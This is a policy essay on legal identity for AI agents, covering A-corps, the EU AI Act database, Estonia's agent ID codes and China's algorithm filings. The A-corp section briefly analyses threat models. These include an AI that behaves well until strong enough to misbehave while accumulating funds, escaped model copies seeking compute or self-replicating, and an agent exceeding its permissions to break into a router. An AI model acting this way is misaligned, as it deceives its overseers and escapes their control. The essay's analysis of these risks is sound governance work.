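Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal form that would give AIs a reason to sort themselves by shared goals, so that officials would not have to work out which AIs share them. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that people own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners must disclose who they are, and a transfer of ownership takes effect only when the parties record it publicly. This settles thin identity, because every act of the company can be traced to a named owner.

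The company also has a digital certificate with a private key, which the owner gives to an AI manager. Whoever holds the key can commit the company to anything the law allows. The manager can issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AIs. In the household example, the company is "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291". One copy of Claude receives a token to inspect the network settings without changing them, and another may spend up to $100. GPT-7 may read the settings to give advice. The Qwen agents may look at nearby routers and take notes.

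A public registry would store the matching public keys and could also list each token's limits. A bank's software could then refuse a $500 payment from the copy with the $100 limit. The bank would not need to know whether it had dealt with the same instance the day before. The company could not argue that a copy had exceeded its authority, as employers sometimes can about employees, because the law would recognise no separate agent inside the company.

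The proposal therefore counts each company as one entry, however many AIs work in it. This seems right for purchases and contracts, but it fits the break-in less well. The contractor's router required only a password, so a Qwen agent permitted only to take notes could still have entered the default one. It would have signed nothing, and the company's records would not show the break-in. Under the proposal, an A-corp has legally acted only if an AI has used its certificate. The contractor would have to prove in some other way that the intruder belonged to A-corp #47291, which is the problem the story began with.

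### The argument from scarce resources

The A-corp is also supposed to produce thick identity, and the argument for this is the most original part of the proposal. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents behave as if they had goals, and they change course when a course of action becomes more costly.
2. Whatever an agent's goal, it needs resources, above all the computing power it runs on.
3. Agents will hold these resources through A-corps, where courts can reach them.
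4. A manager that gives broad control to an AI with different goals will lose the resources to it. Managers will therefore share such control only with AIs of like goals.
5. Managers that choose badly will run out of money, and the companies that survive will be those whose AIs pull in the same direction.

If all this holds, a court can deter the whole collection of AIs by awarding damages against the company, without knowing how many AIs there are or what their goals are.

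Arbel and colleagues' claim about goals concerns only how an AI behaves, not whether it fears a fine or minds losing money. They point out that agents already switch tools when one fails, and they have built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and see how language models adapt. Models plausibly react to a penalty presented to them, but it is less clear whether a penalty would affect an agent in the middle of a real job. Suppose the agent has been told to get concert tickets by midnight. A judgment against the company would come next year, and nothing in the agent's instructions gives it a stake in next year's balance. The threat then works only if a longer-lived manager above the agent acts to protect the balance and controls the agent well.

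The threat of losing assets would not deter an AI that can achieve its goal with a single harmful act, because it would have no further use for the company's money. A related fear in AI safety is that a system will behave well until it is strong enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gather funds in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, less visibly, whereas the state could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets. They add that an AI with a lawful way to prosper would gain less by going rogue, and that other A-corps that profit from order would help to stop it. This is a fair answer as long as courts can still seize the assets, but it offers little protection against harm done within hours.

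The premise about computing power is the firmest, because an AI that isn't running does nothing. Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen copy of a model's parameters to DNA in a test tube. An escaped copy would need to buy computing power, and sellers would prefer customers they could sue. But some computing power is available without a contract. A small open-weight model can run on a machine its owner has already paid for, and an intruder can use other people's machines. Blycha and colleagues cite work that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether models could copy themselves without access to a data centre. If that became easier, sellers could do less to stop an escaped copy by refusing to deal with it.

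The AIs in an A-corp probably wouldn't control its resources either. An AI without a company could control a cryptocurrency wallet, which requires no court to recognise its owner, or use its user's bank account, whereas a company's human owner can overrule its AIs. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that an owner who dislikes what the AIs do with the money could take it all out as dividends and close the company. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead pay the AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend a little on goals of their own, but most people who set up an assistant would expect to keep the profits. If the AIs can't use the money for their own goals, damages threaten those goals only indirectly, because they could end the AIs' work.

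The argument that an AI with resources will share them carefully is persuasive within its limits. In the paper's example, one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the company's key. It can let the other copy research taxis to the airport, watch how it behaves, and extend its permissions later. It has good reason to be careful, because no court will help if it hands over full control and the other copy misuses it.

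The same strict rule makes theft of the master key very serious. The manager can revoke a stolen token, just as an IT department cancels the login on a stolen laptop. But a thief with the master key has all the manager's powers, and the law treats whatever the thief signs as the company's act. The honest AIs and their owner would then suffer for the thief's wrongs, as Anna did for Betty's. The registry would need a way for the human owner to replace the key quickly, and courts would need some exception for acts between the theft and the replacement. That exception would tempt owners to falsely report a theft whenever an agent did something expensive.

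A manager's caution also helps only if it can recognise AIs with similar goals. Arbel and colleagues cite early evidence that models have some access to their own internal states. A manager might use that access to infer the goals of an exact copy, but it would learn little about a copy with different instructions, and less about another company's model. To address this, they turn to selection, but selection acts after the damage is done. It also removes companies that lose money, which are not always the ones that do harm, so a well-organised A-corp that defrauds people and is seldom caught would thrive.

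Unless the law sets a substantial minimum for capital or insurance, the prospect of losing its assets will not discipline an A-corp that has almost none. Suppose an owner funds an A-corp with $500 and has it take large risks. If it makes a profit, the owner collects it. If it injures someone, the victim receives at most $500, and the owner can start another company the next day. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage this, and customers to avoid companies that could not pay for damage. Courts could also hold the owner personally liable for an inadequately funded company. But customers' caution does not protect bystanders, and a lawsuit to reach the owner is slow.

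### A mandate or an incentive

Werbach's bond, which only the highest of his three tiers requires, addresses this problem directly. It is held in a smart contract, a program that can release the money automatically when its conditions are met. The agreed terms for disputes are written as a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read. Like Arbel and colleagues, Werbach does not have to discover where one agent ends and the next begins, because registration itself creates the legal unit.

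The two proposals differ on whether to compel registration. Werbach relies on incentives, above all limited liability. Arbel and colleagues also begin with incentives but think they will fall short, for four reasons. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to check its registration. An agent that intends to deceive will present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer an untraceable agent. And many honest businesses would rather not check, since checking costs money and ignorance gives them a convenient excuse.

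They would therefore require AI agents to register before taking economically significant actions. Businesses would have to check that agents are registered, a duty much like Hadfield's, and those that failed to do so could share liability for any resulting harm. Anyone who presented false credentials would face civil or criminal penalties. As a milder alternative, they suggest requiring registration only in fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

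The case for mandatory registration looks stronger, because limited liability is worth most to owners who expect victims to find them. Owners who expect to stay hidden gain nothing by registering, so a voluntary register would attract the people who least need watching. Werbach's bond would still improve the compulsory scheme, because it sets money aside for victims before anything goes wrong. Werbach would also run the register on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central authority. Arbel and colleagues think that is the wrong tool, because the register's purpose is to let the state govern the agents.

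### Do the owners escape liability?

The common objection to making an AI-run business a legal person is that the human behind it escapes liability. Suppose an A-corp has $5,000 in assets and its agents cause $200,000 of damage. If the owner would otherwise have been liable for careless supervision, the company form might save the owner $195,000 at the victim's expense.

Arbel and colleagues answer that limited liability does not always protect the owner. A court can disregard the company and hold the owner liable if the owner underfunded it, mixed its money with personal money or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongful act is liable regardless, as is a developer who negligently built the AI. They want courts to use these powers freely because people could so easily multiply such companies. Where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm, they argue, suing a human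 deters nobody. The victim may then do better than today, since a claim against the company yields $5,000 and a claim against a blameless user might yield nothing.

The reply works in theory, though it leaves a lot to be settled by expensive litigation. Also, one of their two reasons for limited liability is that it would encourage people to set up A-corps, and that reason disappears once the law makes A-corps compulsory. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

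Registration does not strictly require personhood either. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. The agent would then resemble a registered ship, and claims would be brought against the person or company behind it. This design keeps the owner identifiable and avoids the shell problem, but it gives up what Arbel and colleagues care about most, a unit that the law can reward and punish separately from its owner.

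Other critics worry less about individual owners than about power. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly serve crime. In mid-2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system. The A-corp's inventors reply to Harari in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the choice is whether they do so anonymously or under names and with assets that the law can reach. This reply addresses anonymity, but a fully registered A-corp could still grow rich and influential. To limit this, the inventors' longer paper relies on taxes, redistribution and voters who remain free to keep AI companies out of critical sectors.

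### Companies without people in Argentina and Delaware

Harari was reacting to an Argentine bill. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government asked Congress to allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents, as part of a larger reform that would replace the 1972 companies law. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. According to *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026), Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the idea in the Senate on 24 June and saw no reason to expect such companies to be less safe than others.

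The bill then stalled. The government's allies revived the committee debate on 11 August despite continuing criticism (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Specialists gave the senators conflicting advice, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026), and the bill was still in committee that month.

Under Article 14, an automated company would have to declare in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its agents cause. The A-corp's inventors approve of that liability rule but call the naming rule "a label, not a leash", because the bill doesn't provide for keys, a special registry or disclosure of the people who ultimately own the company. An Argentine cheated by an agent could sue the company if the agent gave the company's name. If the agent gave no name,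 or a false one, the bill provides no way to link the agent to the company.

Delaware, where many large US businesses are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so an A-corp with AIs at the top would need a change in the statute. Delaware's limited liability companies are more flexible, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software can already control a legal entity through private agreements. But the certificate that creates such a company does not have to name its owners, which is nearly the opposite of what Arbel and colleagues want. They find better precedents in Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognise organisations whose members govern them through software. Both states' laws allow digital rules to replace human managers, although neither was written to identify the person behind an AI agent.

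## The EU database of high-risk AI systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the European Commission to run a database of "high-risk" AI systems, which are mainly those sold for sensitive uses such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan. Article 49 sets out who must register, and Article 71 sets up the database. Whether a system belongs in the database depends on what it is sold or used for. This criterion works fairly well for a program that does one job but badly for an agent that does whatever its user asks.

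### Who must register, and for which uses

The provider has the main duty and must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. This duty also applies to providers outside the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. A public authority that uses a high-risk system must also register that use. A private company that only uses one does not have to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database.

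Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use:

| Area | Example | Where the entry goes |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising faces at a distance | Public section, or restricted section for police, migration and border uses |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in a water supply | A national register |
| Education | Marking exams | Public section |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Public section |
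| Essential services | Credit scoring, decisions on benefits | Public section |
| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable evidence is | Restricted section |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping to examine asylum claims | Restricted section |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to apply the law | Public section |

The annex covers specific uses within each area. Under employment, for example, it includes recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring, but a program that only prints payslips would not count. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk, but providers do not have to enter it in this database.

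Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the restricted section, and its entries also contain less information than public ones. The provider of a police system leaves out the instructions for use and the description of what data the system uses and how it works. A police force that registers its use of the system does not have to summarize its assessment of the effects on people's rights. Secrecy about police methods explains why the public can't read these entries, but it is a weaker reason for leaving information out of a section that only officials can read.

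### A hiring tool from classification to entry

Suppose a Danish company sells Shortlister, a program that reads job applications and scores each candidate from 0 to 100. Annex III covers systems meant for filtering applications or evaluating candidates, so Shortlister is high-risk. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions and technical documents. The company therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification by calling Shortlister a "document tool" in the contract while promoting it to recruiters as a way to find the best candidate.

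Before selling Shortlister, the company has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include suitable training data, automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system. Because Shortlister is a hiring tool, the company checks compliance itself and signs a declaration that the system conforms. Among the systems in Annex III, only some biometric ones need a certificate from an outside body. The database is therefore only a register, since no official has to approve Shortlister before it is sold.

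The company then proves its identity, with documents that vary between member states, and fills in an online form. Under Annex VIII, the entry would contain:

- the company's name, address and contact details;
- the product's trade name and any other reference needed to trace it;
- its intended purpose;
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works;
- whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled, and in which EU countries the company has sold it;
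- copies of the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use.

This one entry covers every running copy of Shortlister. If the city of Aarhus uses the program, it adds an entry that links to the company's and summarises the city's own assessment of the effects on people's rights. A private bank that uses Shortlister adds no entry, so a candidate it rejects could learn from the database what Shortlister does, but not that the bank had used it. A separate rule in the Act requires the bank to tell her that.

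A provider that doesn't register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure is the limit. Supplying false or misleading information in reply to an authority's request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. An authority that finds an unregistered system must first order the provider to register it, and can take the system off the market if the provider does not.

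Officials could cut Shortlister off by cancelling its entry under Hadfield's proposal, but not under the Act. A recall order applies to the product itself, and the entry only records the new status. Most customers have no duty to check the database. Public authorities are the exception, because they may not use a high-risk system that they find is missing from it. If Shortlister were unregistered, Aarhus could not use it, while the bank could continue until an authority intervened. The Act thus contains a version of Hadfield's counterparty check that is limited to public buyers.

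### An agent that hires on Monday and shops on Tuesday

Suppose a hotel owner subscribes to a general-purpose agent. She might tell it one day to read forty applications for a receptionist's job and invite the five best candidates to an interview, and the next day to buy towels.

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (2026), law professor Hacker and business school professor Holweg write that an agent intended to manage job applications could be high-risk, while one intended to book flights or restaurant tables typically is not. A general-purpose agent does not become high-risk merely because somebody could use it to hire people. They point out that Article 25 of the Act covers cases where someone turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, and that this rule would be redundant if all such systems were high-risk from the start.

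The company that makes the hotel owner's agent therefore has nothing to register. The duty passes to her on Monday because, under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) similarly reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that the user sets the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

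Before the agent opened the first application, the hotel owner should therefore have written technical documentation, examined the quality of the training data, signed a declaration of conformity and registered in the database as the provider of a hiring system. She has probably never heard of the database. Even a large employer with lawyers would struggle, because the company that trained the model has most of the information needed for these steps. Hacker and Holweg call compliance "almost impossible" for such new providers.

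The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The original provider of a system must now give a new provider sufficient technical documentation, warn it of known failures and allow it technical access for testing. Authorities can fine original providers that refuse. But these duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. An AI company can put that condition in its terms of use, which would leave the hotel owner no better off than before the amendment. Another paragraph requires suppliers of a high-risk system's components to agree in writing on the help they will give, though a small hotel is in no position to negotiate with a leading AI company.

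Suppose a hotel owner uses an AI agent to rank job applicants on Monday and buy towels on Tuesday. Ranking applicants requires registration, but buying towels does not. If the owner registered the agent, the database would describe a hiring system that spends most of the year ordering supplies. If 10,000 small employers did the same, the database would contain 10,000 entries for one product, all written by people who know little about how it works. It is much more likely that none of them would register. An authority would have trouble noticing the missing entries, because the evidence that the agent ranked applicants is in the hotel's account and the AI company's logs.

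The agent may also pick the purpose itself. If its owner tells it only to make sure that someone covers the front desk in August, it might call a staffing agency, or it might advertise the job and rank the applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, and no person decided that the agent should do it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* explains that the Act's concept of purpose comes from product safety law, where the manufacturer normally decides what a product is for. The Act's ban on manipulative systems avoids much of this difficulty because it can apply whatever purpose the provider declared.

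Requiring registration of every agent that can rank job applicants would cover nearly all general-purpose agents, and officials would learn very little from the entries. Hacker and Holweg consider a narrower idea, a special regime for "base agents" that many businesses build into their own products. One of their examples is an agent that evaluates people and could serve employers, universities and hospitals. Checking it once, at the company that builds it, would cost less than making every customer check it. Another example is a coding agent that installs security updates on computers around the world. A mistake by that agent could do enormous damage, but its work falls under none of the eight areas, so the present rules would not require its registration. The main argument against a special regime is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, for which the Act already has separate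 rules. This is less convincing for the coding agent, whose risk depends heavily on the access its builder gives it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) starts from what an agent can do. It argues that a provider should first make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to, the data that flows between them and the people it affects. The provider can then match each action to the laws it triggers. The hotel owner's agent would have the same inventory on Monday and Tuesday, showing that it can read applications and write to candidates. An official would learn more from this than from a stated purpose of "general assistance". But an agent with a web browser can do most of what a person can do on a website, so its inventory would have to be either very long or rather vague.

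### Declaring a system not high-risk

Some systems fall within the eight areas but have little effect on what happens to people. Article 6(3) lets the provider declare such a system not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. One example of a procedural task, according to the law firm Freshfields, is turning unstructured information into structured data. If the Danish company also sold a program that copied the dates and job titles from CVs into a table, that program might qualify. Shortlister would not, because it profiles people, and a system that does so is always high-risk.

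Splitting Shortlister into several small agents wouldn't do much to keep it out of the high-risk category either. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Freshfields describes them, a component of a high-risk system can stay outside that category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The guidelines take the same approach to agents that work together.

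No authority approves the provider's declaration. The original Act required the provider to record its reasoning and register the system anyway. The registration had to state which condition the provider relied on and briefly explain why. Officials could look through the exempted hiring tools and investigate any that seemed suspicious.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) described the requirement as a burden on providers whose systems did only narrow or procedural tasks. The Commission estimated that the whole package, which also changed many other rules, would save roughly €297 million to €433 million. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the proposal to drop the registration, while civil society groups and some legislators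 feared a loophole in enforcement.

The critics had the better argument. A provider that wrongly declares its system exempt also escapes all the other duties for high-risk systems, so these declarations are among the things authorities most need to check. The provider would still have its written assessment on file, but officials can't ask for it if they don't know the product exists. The registration form is also short compared with the documentation that a high-risk system requires.

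In January 2026, a leading member of the European Parliament on the file called for restoring the registration duty and explicitly covering AI agents in the Act (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI law changes should cover AI agents, ban sexual deepfakes*). Parliament and the member states' governments restored the duty in a provisional deal in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The law firm Travers Smith noted in *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* that providers would have to supply less information than before.

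The final text removes two fields from the form for exempted systems: the summary of the provider's grounds and the list of EU countries where it had put the system on the market. An official can still see that a company relies on, for example, the condition for preparatory work, but has to write to the company to find out why. An official in Portugal can no longer tell from the entry whether the company sells the product there. These changes make weak declarations harder to spot, although the systems are still visible to the authorities and the public. The European Union justified the shorter form as a way to reduce costs while preserving that visibility.

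The penalty for skipping this registration is also less clear than for high-risk systems. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million, but the Act's list of offences with that ceiling does not include failing to register an exempted system. National law therefore sets the penalty in most cases. The omnibus closes the gap for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, because the Office can impose fines up to the same ceiling for a breach of any applicable rule in the Act. It supervises most systems built by the company that also made the underlying model. A provider that misclassifies its system to avoid the high-risk requirements also faces a fine, whichever authority discovers the misclassification.

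The call to cover agents explicitly had almost no effect. The final regulation mentions agentic AI once, in a list of codes for the kinds of system a certification body is competent to assess. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* states that the rules for AI systems and models already apply to agents. This is legally correct, but it leaves the hotel owner responsible for documents that she cannot write.

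### When the duty starts, and whether the database is running

The rules for high-risk systems in the eight areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus took effect six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

However, the omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in Section 5. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reported that companies might therefore still have to register by August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, also lists the duty as formally applicable from that month. But Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, gives December 2027 as the deadline for most systems in the eight areas.

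Secure Privacy's date is the more realistic one. Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, and Section 3 contains the provision that links a provider's failure to register to the €15 million fine, so neither applies yet. Companies also can't register yet because, according to Henning, the Commission does not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027.

A trial version of the database is online. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* page calls it the official database but labels it "POC", for proof of concept. In August 2026, the newest of the 22 uses listed on the Commission's *Deployments* page was a "Top AI Candidate Selection Manager". Others included VisionAI 3000, which The Hague's police supposedly use for education, and AI_BIAS, from a deployer named "six-seven". These are plainly test data, and there appear to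 be no genuine entries yet.

The database will also be incomplete when it opens. A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. If the Danish company launches Shortlister in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without registering it. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A hiring agent would probably lose its exemption sooner than Shortlister, because its maker is likely to replace the underlying model within months. Authorities would then have to decide whether the new model counts as a significant design change.

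## Identity numbers for agents in Estonia and China

The EU's database will describe a hiring program by its purpose, but this does not work for an agent with no fixed purpose. Estonia, an EU member, plans instead to give a second identity number, for use by machines, to the person an agent works for. China has assigned numbers to algorithms and AI services for several years, and in June 2026 it published a standard that also covers agents.

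Estonia wants its identity numbers to let people give an agent limited powers. China's older numbers help officials oversee services that can influence the public, while the new standard is meant to help agents from different companies work together.

### An agent that logs in as its owner

Estonia's 1.3 million residents use digital IDs to sign documents, see a doctor and marry. The system treats every user who logs in as human. As Stan explains in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026), an agent cannot legally authenticate itself or sign anything, so it has to use its owner's login, which gives it access to everything the owner can reach.

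Suppose Mari, who lives in Tartu, logs in and lets an agent take over to prepare her tax return. The agent needs only her income records, but her digital identity also gives it access to her prescriptions and her children's school records. If the agent files the return before she has read it, the tax board's log will show that Mari filed it. If she later disputes a deduction, neither she nor the tax board can tell from the log whether she or the agent entered it.

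On 17 June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal to give AI agents digital identities. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes "AI ID codes" that would let an agent act for a person, company or organisation within set limits. For example, an owner could allow the agent only to view data, to draw up a payment, or to spend up to a certain amount.

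In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, writes that the plan extends to agents a system that Estonians already use to act for one another, without creating new rights or legal personhood. Ilves rejects the interpretation of some newspapers, which took the plan to mean that Estonia was about to grant legal rights to software. A former minister also wondered in print whether the country was preparing to admit its first non-human member of society.

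### A second number for the same person

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code. State registries, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it. They also use it to identify people when they exchange data over X-Road, a network that carries several billion queries a year, most of them between machines. The code appears on invoices and class lists, so it isn't secret. A stranger who knows someone's code still can't log in as that person without their ID card or phone and their PIN.

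Because everybody has such an address, one person can give another a limited mandate. For example, Mari's accountant can log in as herself and file Mari's taxes. The tax and customs board alone offers more than 190 permissions. Every mandate records who grants it, who receives it, what the recipient may do and when it ends.

An agent has no place in this system because it has no address. In the design that Ilves described in August 2026, Mari would ask for a second code in the same format as her first, but from a series beginning with 9. A separate register would link it to her. She could then give the new code a mandate, just as she does with her accountant:

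| Who grants | Who receives | What the recipient may do | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mari's personal code | Her accountant's personal code | Prepare and submit tax returns | 31 December |
| Mari's personal code | Mari's agent code, beginning with 9 | Prepare tax returns | 31 March |

If the agent now tried to submit the return, the tax board's software would find no permission to submit and would reject the attempt. The software would not have to assess whether the agent was competent or honest. The log would also show which figures the agent had entered and which came from Mari.

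Ilves calls the second code a "digital twin" of the person, though he asks readers to suggest a better name. It is linked to one or more agents and does not represent a particular program. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, another Estonian technologist, who points out that somebody might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day. Kotka thinks that person needs one separate identity to entrust to all of them, regardless of the software in use.

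This avoids the counting problem in Arbel and colleagues' story of the seventeen copies, but the code provides only what they call thin identity, a link to the person behind the agents. If Mari runs a tax agent and a shopping agent under the same code, her bank will know that one of her agents made a payment but will need further records to tell which one. Mari will also need such records if she wants to cut off only the shopping agent.

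Mandates become harder to check when one agent passes work to another. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each step in the chain should narrow what the next agent may do. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, handles one step well, but no standard now in use lets a service verify a whole chain. The mandate in the table covers one step, from Mari to her agent code. If her tax agent had another company's agent convert her foreign income into euros, the tax board would see only Mari's agent code and would not know that the other company's software had supplied the figures.

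### One agent for each person

The June announcement covered companies and organisations as well as individuals, and the initial plan let one person register several agents. By October the government had narrowed the plan so that, at first, only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic. The government will see how that works before expanding the scheme.

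A small start limits the damage if something goes wrong. But it leaves out companies, whose agents are likely to move the most money and sign the most contracts. Kettleby, which supplies the shopkeeping agent, could not get a code, and neither could Mari's accountant for her firm.

The limit's effect on Mari depends on what "one agent" means. If the code is a machine identity in Kotka's sense, she can use it for any number of programs. If the register ties it to a particular program, she has to choose between the tax agent and the shopping agent. The one she leaves out would still have to log in as her, which is the problem the code was supposed to solve.

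### Cybernetica's objections

The economy ministry allowed 12 days for comments on the draft. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers all criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The most damaging response came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital state. It sent 11 pages of objections, called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised the ministries not to approve it.

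Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told the public broadcaster ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a way to authenticate itself and sign as securely as people do with an ID card or the phone-based systems Mobile-ID and Smart-ID.

Without such a credential, the tax board would have to either accept the number alone, which anyone who had seen it could use, or keep asking for Mari's own login. With her login, the agent would still have all her access and could leave out the number.

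Strong protection is also harder to build for an agent than for a person. Mari has to type her PIN herself, but an agent that works through the night has to use its key without her, and an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to use the key too. Ansper warned that overall security could fall if agents had weaker security than people and their owners gave them broad authority. For example, a thief today needs Mari's phone or card and her PIN to sign a contract as her. If she had authorised her agent code to sign contracts, breaking into her laptop might be enough.

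Narrow mandates would reduce this danger considerably. A thief who stole a key valid only for preparing tax returns could still read Mari's income records, but he could not sell her flat. Most of the scheme's benefit therefore comes from the mandates. Besides registering the agent, the state would have to connect the agent code to the permission systems that its agencies already run, and banks would have to do the same with theirs.

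Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from the machines acting in their name. Her reply answers the headlines about legal rights well and fits the idea of a second number for the same person, but it does not answer Ansper's objection, because a service cannot reliably make that distinction from a number alone. Registration would also be optional, so an agent could still log in with Mari's own Smart-ID, and the service would be unable to tell it from Mari, as now.

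The agent code would help most with Estonian public services and banks, which already share the personal code. It would help less with one of Vahtras's own examples, an agent that searches for cheap flights and buys a ticket with the user's credit card details. She argued that such risks call for state regulation, but a foreign airline has little reason to query an Estonian register when the card payment goes through anyway.

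The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline; no ministry did. The cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November, less than five months after the announcement. Teige reports that Vahtras presented it as an amendment to the Public Information Act. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the bill is meant to show clearly whether a person or an agent acted, and to ensure that an agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called it a PR stunt. Parliament still has to pass the bill before Mari can register an agent.

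### China's filing numbers

China first required numbers of this kind for recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos, news or products a user sees. Since March 2022, the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations have required a company to file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Officials read this phrase broadly, and their first published list, in August 2022, included shopping and food delivery apps as well as news and video.

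The company has ten working days from launch to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It must supply:

- its name, the form of the service and the field in which it operates;
- the type of algorithm;
- a report in which the company assesses the algorithm itself;
- the text that it intends to make public.

If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number. The company must display this number on its website or app, with a link to the public entry. If a company fails to file, the regulator first issues a warning and sets a deadline. If the company still refuses, officials can suspend updates to the service and fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. The fine is trivial for a large company, but a suspension is serious for a service such as a news app, which depends on updates.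 The regulator can also cancel a filing that a company obtained with false information.

China extended the duty to synthetic images, voices and text in January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI services followed that August. Otsuka and colleagues list them among China's main instruments on AI identity. The measures apply the same test of influence over public opinion, and they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

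The generative AI filing requires much more than the earlier one. Under technical guidance from February 2024, providers are expected to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model refuses at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Local officials review the application before it goes to the national regulator, and companies generally wait for the result before they launch, so the filing works much like a licence. An app that only uses another provider's filed model goes through a lighter registration with a local office. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had listed 302 filed generative AI services, 238 of them added that year. Local offices registered another 105 apps and functions in 2024.

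A few hundred filings are manageable because each one covers a whole service. If a million people in China use the same public assistant to run errands, all their agents come under one number. Someone who receives a fraudulent message from one of these agents could use the number to find the company behind the assistant, but not the user who gave the instruction. A factory that builds a purchasing agent for its own use would probably have no filing number.

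### A common standard for agents

China's State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees standards, went further on 26 June 2026 with a national standard called "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection". Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the state broadcaster described a "unified identity management framework" for all AI agents. The standard's seven parts cover topics including the overall architecture, identity codes and the tools that agents use.

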